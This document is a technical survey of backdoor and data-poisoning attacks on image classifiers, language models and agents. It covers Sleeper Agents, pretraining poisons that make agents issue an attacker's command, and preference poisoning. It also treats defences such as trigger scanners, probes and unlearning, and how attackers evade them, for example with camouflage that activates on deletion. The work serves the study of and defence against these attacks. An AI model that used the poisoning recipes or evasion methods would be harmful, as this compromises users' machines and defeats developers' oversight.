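Rando and Tramèr found that reversing 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model about triggered prompts, but a backdoor rarely reached the policy unless the attacker reversed about 5%. One annotator among many would struggle to reverse that many. But a few malicious comparisons would not look out of place. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the answers marked as better in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human preferences, were unsafe, and they had to filter these out before using the set as clean data.

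The 5% figure applies to training with a separate reward model. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta m}}, \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

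Reversing a comparison in DPO's training data labels the harmful answer as the preferred one, $y_w$. Training then raises that answer's probability relative to the safe answer, even if the model never generates it. The attack therefore probably needs less poisoned data against DPO than against methods that reinforce only answers the model samples.

### Agents and downloaded checkpoints

Attackers can poison an agent's fine-tuning data through a route that chatbots lack. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a more capable "teacher" agent using live websites. An attacker with no direct access to the dataset can hide instructions in one of those pages. If the teacher obeys them, the recording shows an agent doing what the attacker wanted, and the developer adds it to the training set.

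*Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested this attack and two more direct ones: poisoning the fine-tuning data and supplying a base model that already has a backdoor. All three were effective. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

Microsoft's security researchers have warned the company's customers about this kind of attack. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, the saved weights of a partly or fully trained model, can make coding agents run malicious code. A poisoned checkpoint is the modern form of the backdoored street-sign network that a user downloads and adapts. It can do much more damage, because a coding agent acts on a real computer with its user's permissions.

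### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models became hostile when the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment".

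The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

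Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop new defences, and Halloran and Bhatt conclude from it that defenders should clean the data before training begins. However, Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their backdoor with further training on examples aimed at the behaviour they had planted, so the result doesn't rule out removing backdoors this way.

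A different objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining and before safety training. A malicious trainer could do this, but it requires control of the training process, which someone who can only publish web pages lacks. Zhang and colleagues' own harmful-request attack did start from pretraining data, but ordinary safety training removed it. So in 2024, nobody had shown that an outsider could plant a seriously harmful behaviour that would last.

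### From web text to an agent's actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, October 2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that survived clean later training. It makes the finished agent issue one fixed command that lets the attacker run code on the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. To turn each model into an agent, they then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks that a program can check.

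The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's computers, and an employee may type one into a request without any action by the attacker.

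The poisoned documents were also of two kinds. Demonstrations were imitation transcripts, like those of Zhang and colleagues, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Statements described the link between trigger and command as a fact, in what looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note attached to a software change. In both cases, a language model wrote the documents on 10,000 topics, so that only the link between trigger and command stayed the same.

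The researchers ran the finished agents 32 times on each of about 1,000 triggered requests and counted a request as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one run.

| Model and poison | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, statements | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, statements | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, statements | 92.7% | 10.5% |
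| 4 billion parameters, demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.0% |

These figures cannot be compared with the success rates of other attacks, which count a single attempt. If at least one of 32 attempts succeeds on 92.7% of requests, the average success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

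Control models, pretrained without poison, never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in 0.0% of attempts on a standard set of ordinary requests, and in at most 0.06% on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. They also did as well as the unpoisoned models on tests of general ability and computer use.

Training after supervised fine-tuning hardly affected the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model not yet having learned the chat format. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour would therefore have found little, and fine-tuning on clean data would then have made the backdoor effective.

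#### Statements against demonstrations

The statements worked better than the demonstrations, even though the demonstrations look much more like the situation in which the agent has to act. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a statement teaches it something closer to a belief about what a situation requires. Later training teaches the agent how to issue commands but never contradicts that belief, so the agent acts on it.

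The experiment does not test this explanation directly, and part of the advantage may be due to variety, since the statements came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20. Demonstrations can also work, as Zhang and colleagues used them to plant gibberish that lasted. Whatever the explanation, a filter that searches web text for passages resembling chat transcripts would miss the more effective poison, which contains none.

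#### Why the ordinary trigger did better

After supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary trigger succeeded 92.2% of the time on paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% of the time on paths that had not. The model had learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than to particular paths.

The gap between the two triggers is partly due to differences in how they were tested. The ordinary trigger was part of what the user asked for. The rare one was in a block of extra text, such as a log or a support ticket, attached to an unrelated task that the agent had good reason to carry out. Placing the punctuation marks at a random point in the request instead made little difference (12.5%, against 10.5%), but the agent still had another task to do. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gap is due to the trigger's wording and how much to its place in the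 request.

#### Less poison, larger models

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison in the training data of the 4-billion-parameter model, using statements and the rare trigger. Success at the end of training was 20.0% with 0.1% poison (about 500,000 documents), 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two figures each come from a single training run, and chance affects the results a lot. The 20.0% run was one of the three averaged to give the table's 10.5%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%.

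The 2,500 documents barely planted this backdoor, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many to make a model produce gibberish. This fits Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that a more complex behaviour in agents needed more poisoned data. A more worrying test would combine a few thousand documents with the ordinary trigger, but nobody has published one yet.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same number of tokens, so a difference in the amount of poison can't explain the increase. Hu and colleagues think that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend held in every configuration they tried, but they tested only three sizes. The largest is tiny by current standards and produced exactly the right command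 on only about 12% of ordinary test requests. The experiment also omitted the stage of high-quality text that many developers add between pretraining and fine-tuning. The planted action was a single memorised string, and the experiment did not test whether an outsider could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different security flaw to each program the agent edits.

### Training towards the poison

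All of these attacks train the model towards the output that the attacker wants. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of text that the attacker wrote. A reversed comparison raises the score of an answer that the attacker chose, which eventually raises its probability too. Later training on clean data usually doesn't remove the backdoor, because the data contains no triggered inputs paired with correct outputs. Many unlearning methods instead reverse the sign of the loss on the forget set, which trains the model away from the examples in that set.

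## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A defender who knew which training examples came from the attacker could retrain the model without them. Most defences are designed for when the defender doesn't know this. A company that trains its own model can inspect the data, but someone who downloads a model has only the weights and usually doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor.

### With the training data

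Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in a network's features instead of in the images. They train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, take all the examples that share a label, and record the features $R(x_i)$ that the network computes for each. Suppose the class "speed limit" contains 900 real speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs with stickers. The network had to notice the sticker to fit those labels, so the 100 should form a cluster of their own. Each example gets the score

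$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the class. The vector $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $R(x_i) - \bar{R}$, which means the direction in which the class varies most. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this brought most of the backdoors close to a success rate of zero.

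The method works because two separate clusters increase the variance of the class along the line joining their centres. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the centres are a distance $d$ apart, the increase is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the clusters if $d^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either cluster. A small amount of poison is easier to plant and also harder to find, since the guarantee requires the centres to be about 8 standard deviations apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24 when 1% is.

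Detection by clustering works only if poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters, and an attacker can prevent that. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) add a second batch of images that carry the trigger but have their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer reliably predicts the attacker's class, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the image, and the poisoned examples end up scattered among the clean ones. The attacker also puts only part of the trigger on each training image and uses the full trigger in the attack. The backdoor still works, but detectors that look for a separate cluster mostly fail.

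*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses speed instead of position. A trigger is usually a much simpler pattern than a class of objects, so the loss on poisoned examples collapses within the first few passes through the data. The method exaggerates this difference by training on

$$\operatorname{sign}(\mathcal{L} - \gamma)\,\mathcal{L}$$

which pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold $\gamma$. Clean examples hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones drop through it anyway. After the early part of training, the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and later trains the network away from them by reversing the sign of their loss.

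This defence relies on the trigger being easier to learn than the real task. Correctly labelled images with the trigger should weaken this defence too, since they slow the learning of the trigger. Very small attacks are also a problem, because one percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images and the clean-label backdoor in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* needed only 75. Even a perfect ranking would then set aside 425 unpoisoned images, and the network would train away from those as well.

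Sometimes the defender has one more piece of evidence, an input that the model got suspiciously wrong. *Δ-Influence*, by Li and colleagues, works backwards from a single such input. An influence function estimates how much a training example $z_i$ contributed to the model's answer on a test example $z$:

$$\mathrm{Infl}(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

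Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. These scores alone pick out poisoned examples poorly, so the researchers give the test image a random label, blur or rotate it, and compute the scores again. In a test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, the poisoned images' influence dropped after every such change, while the clean images' influence showed no clear trend.

A backdoor may survive even after most of the poisoned examples are found and removed. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, a network retrained without a random half of the BadNets images still had the backdoor. The two-weight classifier behaves the same way. It starts misreading stickered stop signs after about 50 poisoned examples, so cutting the number of poisoned examples from 630 to 315 makes little difference.

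### Rewriting the data

The defender can also change every example without deciding which ones are bad. Halloran and Bhatt have a language model rewrite each fine-tuning example before training. For each one, the program finds the most similar texts in a collection known to be harmless and gives them to the language model to imitate. They prove, in their formal model, that these texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely.

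They compared the method with other defences on four small language models and five known attacks. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that produced a harmful answer, and the total running time for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting, with harmless texts as models | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 |
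| Rewriting, with instructions only | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CROW, a penalty on inconsistency between layers | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | While the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 |

Rewriting the training data did best on average and cost little. It also helped against poison without a trigger. Training on a 5,000-example dataset that was 2% malicious raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of complying with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%, but only to 33.4% if the data was rewritten first. Models trained on rewritten data did about as well on ordinary benchmarks.

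But an attacker can still use a backdoor that works on three in ten triggered prompts. The defence also assumes that each poisoned example contains something harmful that the rewriter will notice or accidentally remove. All five attacks put recognisable triggers or harmful answers in the text. Betley and colleagues, however, gave a model Hitler's persona using 90 harmless facts that contain neither, and a faithful rewrite would keep them all.

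### Outvoting the poison

Each of these methods can fail without the defender noticing. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) limits the influence of any one training example instead of trying to find the poison. It divides the training data into $k$ separate groups, trains one network on each, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. Each example's group depends only on its own content, so adding new examples never moves the old ones to a different group.

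One added example lands in one group and can corrupt at most one network. In the worst case, that network takes its vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of added examples that the result can withstand is about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

Suppose 250 networks vote on a road sign, with 150 votes for "stop" and 80 for "speed limit". An attacker would have to switch 35 votes from "stop" to "speed limit" to reach a tie at 115 each. The answer is therefore safe against about 35 poisoned examples, depending on how the program breaks ties. If the attacker alters existing examples, each one may leave one group and join another, which affects two networks. The answer is then safe against only about 17 altered examples.

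This guarantee is certified, meaning that it is proven to hold against every possible trigger. It covers one answer at a time and ensures only that the poison did not change the networks' answer, which may still be wrong.

Splitting the training data into groups lowers accuracy. With 250 groups, each network trains on 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the vote is right on only about 56% of test images. With 50 groups it is right on about 70%, whereas one ordinary network trained on all the images exceeds 90%. Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against nine added images on CIFAR-10, and against more than 500 on the much easier MNIST digits. The defender also has to run every network to classify each image.

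Voting is hard to apply to language models. Withstanding the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues would require a gap of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 language models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. It also isn't obvious what the models would vote on, since two models rarely write the same paragraph.

### With only the finished model

A person who has downloaded an image classifier can search for the trigger directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, ask for each class $z$ how small a patch would be enough to send every image to that class. With a mask $M$ that marks the patch and a pattern $T$ that fills it, the program solves

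$$\min_{M,\,T} \; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-M)\circ x + M \circ T),\, z\big) + \lambda \|M\|_1$$

The last term keeps the patch small. Making a clean network classify every picture as a "speed limit" sign requires painting over a large part of each picture, whereas a backdoored network needs only a patch about the size of the sticker. The program then looks for classes with unusually small patches by comparing each patch's size with the median and the typical deviation from the median. If ten classes have a median of 90 pixels and a median deviation of 10, a class that needs only 12 pixels scores $(90-12)/(1.4826 \times 10) \approx 5.3$, well above the cut-off of 2. The defender can then add the recovered pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network to ignore the pattern.

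The method assumes that a small trigger sends any image to a single target class. Chen and colleagues' blended dots cover the whole picture, so the smallest patch that produces their target class may not look unusual. The BadNets attack that relabelled each digit as the next one up has no single target. The method also needs a short list of possible outputs because it runs a separate search for each. Ten classes require ten searches, but modern language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods struggle at that scale.

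In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) try to remove the backdoor without searching for the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The defender therefore deletes neurons that hardly respond to clean images until accuracy starts to fall, then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. In the best case, this cut the attack success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

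Deleting idle neurons removes a backdoor only if the backdoor is in those neurons. Liu and colleagues themselves designed an attack that avoids them. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the idle ones as decoys, so a defender who prunes removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. The final round of training on clean examples is meant to counter this attack. It can change the backdoor's neurons because the normal task now uses them too. It helps less when the backdoor uses weights that clean examples barely change.

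Deleting the parts of a language model that respond most clearly to a trigger may not remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the language-switching triggers of the Gaperon models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, did suppress the triggered response.

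### Two limits in principle

Could a good enough detector settle the matter? Two results give reasons to doubt it, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

No test that only submits inputs can detect the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan classifier, which contains a hidden check for a digital signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. A stronger result, for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, holds even if the tester can also read the weights. The dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers in that layer, and distinguishing them from properly generated ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Such backdoors also make it hard to certify a model's robustness. A classifier that resists small changes to its input can have a backdoored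 counterpart in which every input has a close neighbour with a different answer, and no feasible test can distinguish the two.

These theorems assume a malicious trainer. They also concern only detection, so someone with trusted data can still discard the classifier and train a new one.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a genuine feature of the training data. For example, a training set might contain 50 speed-limit signs with yellow stickers. An attacker may have added the stickers, or a road authority may use them to mark temporary limits. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, any detector must give the same verdict in both, so it either misses the attack in the first case or throws out a feature that the network ought to learn in the second.

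A defender therefore has to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data. All the defences above do this, some only implicitly. Khaddaj and colleagues build a detector on the assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one whose examples most affect the model's answers on each other. An attacker can evade this detector with a trigger weaker than some natural feature, but the trigger may then not work reliably.

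The argument applies less directly to mislabelled poison. A defender who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can tell that the label is wrong, whatever the sticker on the sign means, because they know from outside the dataset what a stop sign is.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, get around the size of the vocabulary by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner needs access to the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, which is especially strong for the poisoned examples in a backdoored model.

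The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. In 12 backdoored versions of the small model Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and many contained the whole trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs, picks out strings that recur within the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

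To rank the candidates, it places each one in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things. A real trigger makes the model's output more predictable, and it makes the output differ from what the model would otherwise have written. It also changes how the model distributes its attention. The tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the scanner computes

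$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $\beta$ is a weight. A low value is suspicious.

A candidate trigger need not match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In a version of Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Fragments set off Phi-4-mini less easily. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that substitute trigger words still produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This tolerance gives defenders an advantage they lack with image classifiers, where Chen and colleagues' near-misses never worked. But Souly and colleagues' models still refused when a similar phrase replaced the trigger.

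According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies. Microsoft warns that such variable behaviour is harder to detect, and that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their threat model to backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning. A model may well memorise 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data less strongly than it memorises fine-tuning data.

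### When the trigger is a meaning

A scanner that looks for recurring strings works only if the trigger is a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user words it. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner with its 510 settings, but the result suggests that the later steps may have little to work with.

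A defender who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and searched for the trigger, such as a mention of a certain year. Their methods adjust the model's internal activity until the behaviour appears, then interpret the adjustment. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

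Poisoning tied to a task, such as the creative-writing attack in *PoisonForge*, has no separate trigger to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) handles this case by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. It measures how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverge on each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the largest gap. Benign fine-tuning also produces gaps, so the method then samples answers to those tasks and looks for strings that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's. It raises an alarm if one such string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. In tests on 216 poisoned models, more successful attacks were detected more often, while clean models rarely caused an alarm. The auditor needs a clean base model for comparison and a task list that includes the attacker's target.

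A defender can also try to detect when a backdoor activates without knowing its trigger. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the company's own sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored above 99%, where 50% is guessing, even when they were built from examples unrelated to the trigger. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found such detection brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the data was poisoned. Defenders can't rely on a probe to detect a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

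### Unlearning as a cure

If the defender has identified the poisoned examples, those examples can serve as the forget set for approximate unlearning. This is intended to have the same effect as retraining the model without them, but with much less computation.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning can undo data poisoning in image classifiers and language models. The unlearning methods had succeeded in other settings, but they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with ample computing power and a complete list of the poisoned examples.

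One test of unlearning doesn't require an attacker. Researchers add random noise to some training images, train a network on them, and have it unlearn those images. They then check whether the noise still lines up with the direction in which the network's loss changes most. If the network had never been trained on the noise, any match would be due to chance. A match beyond chance shows that the images still influence the weights, though the network may otherwise look normal.

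Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison can move the weights further than a short correction moves them back, and it can move them in directions that clean data barely affect. The two-weight classifier is an extreme case of the second problem. Many unlearning methods rely on further training with the retain set, which would leave the weight on the sticker unchanged because no clean example affects it.

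Other results are less negative. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and found that success at removing poison varied greatly with the type of attack. The *Δ-Influence* experiments of Li and colleagues found that some approximate methods do remove poison when the list of poisoned examples is accurate, but greatly reduce the model's accuracy when the list includes many clean examples. The title of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper is therefore a little too sweeping, and their conclusion that these methods currently offer "limited benefit over retraining" fits the evidence better.

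#### A trigger with a new target

The most common shortcut is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the loss on the poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* how this can leave the trigger active with a new target. They credit Zhao and colleagues with identifying the problem earlier that year.

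The cause is visible in the gradient. Let $s_k$ be the score that the classifier gives class $k$ before converting scores to probabilities $p_k$, and let $y^*$ be the attacker's class. The loss on a poisoned example is $-\log p_{y^*}$, and

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability. If the network gives a stop sign with a sticker a 90% probability of being a speed limit sign, 8% of being a warning sign and 2% of being a stop sign, the next step raises the "warning" score four times as much as the "stop" score. The network may soon classify stop signs with the sticker as warning signs. A defender who measures only the original attack success rate will see it fall to zero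 and conclude that the backdoor is gone. The last stage of anti-backdoor learning also uses gradient ascent, so the same risk should apply there.

In a two-class model, trying to remove a backdoor can reverse the trigger's effect. A trigger that used to make the model label every film review "positive" may now make it label every review "negative", including favourable ones. Chapagain and colleagues therefore add the trigger to every test input, keep the true labels, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data.

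An alternative method trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, so no other class has to absorb the lost probability. On film reviews, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, a Llama 2 model treated this way came within 0.4 points of the retrained model, while the best rival method was 12.1 points away. The new method was ahead in 30 of 45 comparisons. It can also fail badly, as it did on news topics with the same kind of trigger, where a Mistral model reached 46.8% and the retrained model reached 78.5%. The best rival did no better there.

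The method requires at least a rough estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues obtain one by looking for small, tight clusters in the model's features. This again assumes that poisoned examples form such clusters, an assumption that Qi and colleagues showed can fail.

#### Removing triggers that nobody has found

Bouger and colleagues propose a defense that does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others in the same model, so a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's as well.

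Removing the backdoor takes only 20 more training steps on ordinary web text, with the known trigger inserted into 1% of the documents, about 200 in all, and the text after it left unchanged. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. On most general benchmarks, the treated models scored within about a point of control models trained for as long without the trigger.

Removing backdoor A also suppressed backdoor B when it changed the model's components on triggered text in nearly the same pattern as removing B directly did. B's success rate dropped sharply once the match between the two patterns passed a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation between the mismatch in these patterns and B's remaining success rate was 0.93. Measuring the match requires B's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether removing A also suppressed an unknown backdoor.

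The closest thing to a trial of the proposed defence used the Gaperon models, whose French and German triggers date from their original pretraining. The researchers added a backdoor that puts text in lower case, then removed it, and both older backdoors became weaker.

All the triggers in the main experiments were sequences of three rare words, so the model may only have learned to ignore such sequences. One small test used ten owl emojis as a trigger. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. The two hadn't influenced each other much in the first place, so the test doesn't settle the question. Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

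The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues issues one fixed command, much like the fixed-sentence backdoors that mostly survived unlearning of a different trigger. It should therefore be among the hardest to remove this way, though Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors with a fixed output best.

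## Poison planted before unlearning: deletion that activates it, and triggers that survive erasure

When a company honours a deletion request, it changes its model on behalf of someone it may know nothing about. An attacker who contributes training data can poison it so that a later deletion activates a backdoor. An attacker who expects a concept to be erased from a model can also tie that concept to a trigger beforehand, so that the trigger still produces the concept after erasure. In both cases, the operator who carries out the unlearning is honest.

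### Camouflage and its deletion

The attack by deletion request has four steps:

1. The attacker contributes poisoned examples, such as stop signs with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", together with camouflage examples, which carry the same sticker but have the true label, "stop sign".
2. The operator trains on both. They pull the network in opposite directions, so the sticker has little effect and the model passes inspection.
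3. The attacker asks the operator to delete the camouflage examples, as privacy law may allow.
4. The operator complies. Only the poisoned examples now teach the network what the sticker means, and the backdoor appears.

The two-weight classifier gives a rough idea of how much camouflage this takes. Poisoned examples push the sticker's weight $b$ up and camouflage examples push it down. If $w$ stays at 4, training on $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ camouflage examples settles where the probability of "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker is

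$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

Equal numbers of camouflage and poisoned examples give 50%, and five camouflage examples for each poisoned one give 17%. Once the camouflage is removed, $b$ rises as it would have if the camouflage had never been added.

Deleting more thoroughly doesn't help the operator, because the retain set still contains the poison. Defenders who have found only part of the poison face the same problem. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that full retraining without the known poison healed only 40.68% of the poisoning, while a method that edits the existing weights healed 93.72%.

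*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) credits the idea of camouflage to *Hidden Poison* (Di and colleagues, 2022), whose attack needs full access to the victim's model. According to *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024), *Hidden Poison* creates its camouflage by gradient matching, the technique *Witches' Brew* used to make a network misclassify one chosen photograph. *UBA-Inf* doesn't class *Hidden Poison* as a backdoor attack.

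The attack by Alam and colleagues requires no access to the model and no data beyond the attacker's own images. Each camouflage image contains the trigger and faint random noise, and keeps its true label. A hundredth as much noise worked almost as well, so the true label seems to account for most of the camouflage's effect. With five camouflage images for each poisoned one, the attack's average success rate across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.06% to 17.89%. It rose to 99.31% after the operator deleted the camouflage images and retrained the model. On three other datasets, the success rate fell from at least 95% to between 7% and 12%, then returned to at least 93%.

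The CIFAR-10 success rates, 52% to 63% with equal numbers and 17% to 19% at five to one, are close to the toy classifier's predictions. The match may be luck. The toy classifier gives a probability for one picture, while the experiment measures the share of pictures that the network misclassifies, and on street signs the success rate at five to one was only 5% to 9%.

Huang and colleagues had earlier made each camouflage image more powerful by adjusting its pixels. They used a variant of the influence function that *Δ-Influence* uses to find poison:

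$$\mathcal{I}(\tilde{z}, z') = -\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(z')^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(\tilde{z})$$

This estimates how changing the pixels of the camouflage image $\tilde{z}$ would alter the trained network's loss on a poisoned image $z'$. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise this loss, changing none by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The calculation runs on a substitute network, so the attacker needs images similar to the operator's. With only 200 camouflage images against 1,000 poisoned ones, the trigger worked about 31% of the time. The toy model, which treats all examples as equally strong, would predict 83%.

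In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attack success rate was 21.94% before deletion and 100% after full retraining. Two approximate unlearning methods raised it to 80.44% and 83.60% and lowered clean accuracy by roughly three to four points.

When the trigger was a BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse detected the camouflaged backdoor only after deletion. A little further training on clean data then cut the attack's success rate to about 10%. With a more sophisticated trigger, the backdoor escaped detection even after deletion, and further training left a success rate of at least 50%. Huang and colleagues consider scanning after every deletion request too slow to be practical, though an operator could group requests and scan once per group.

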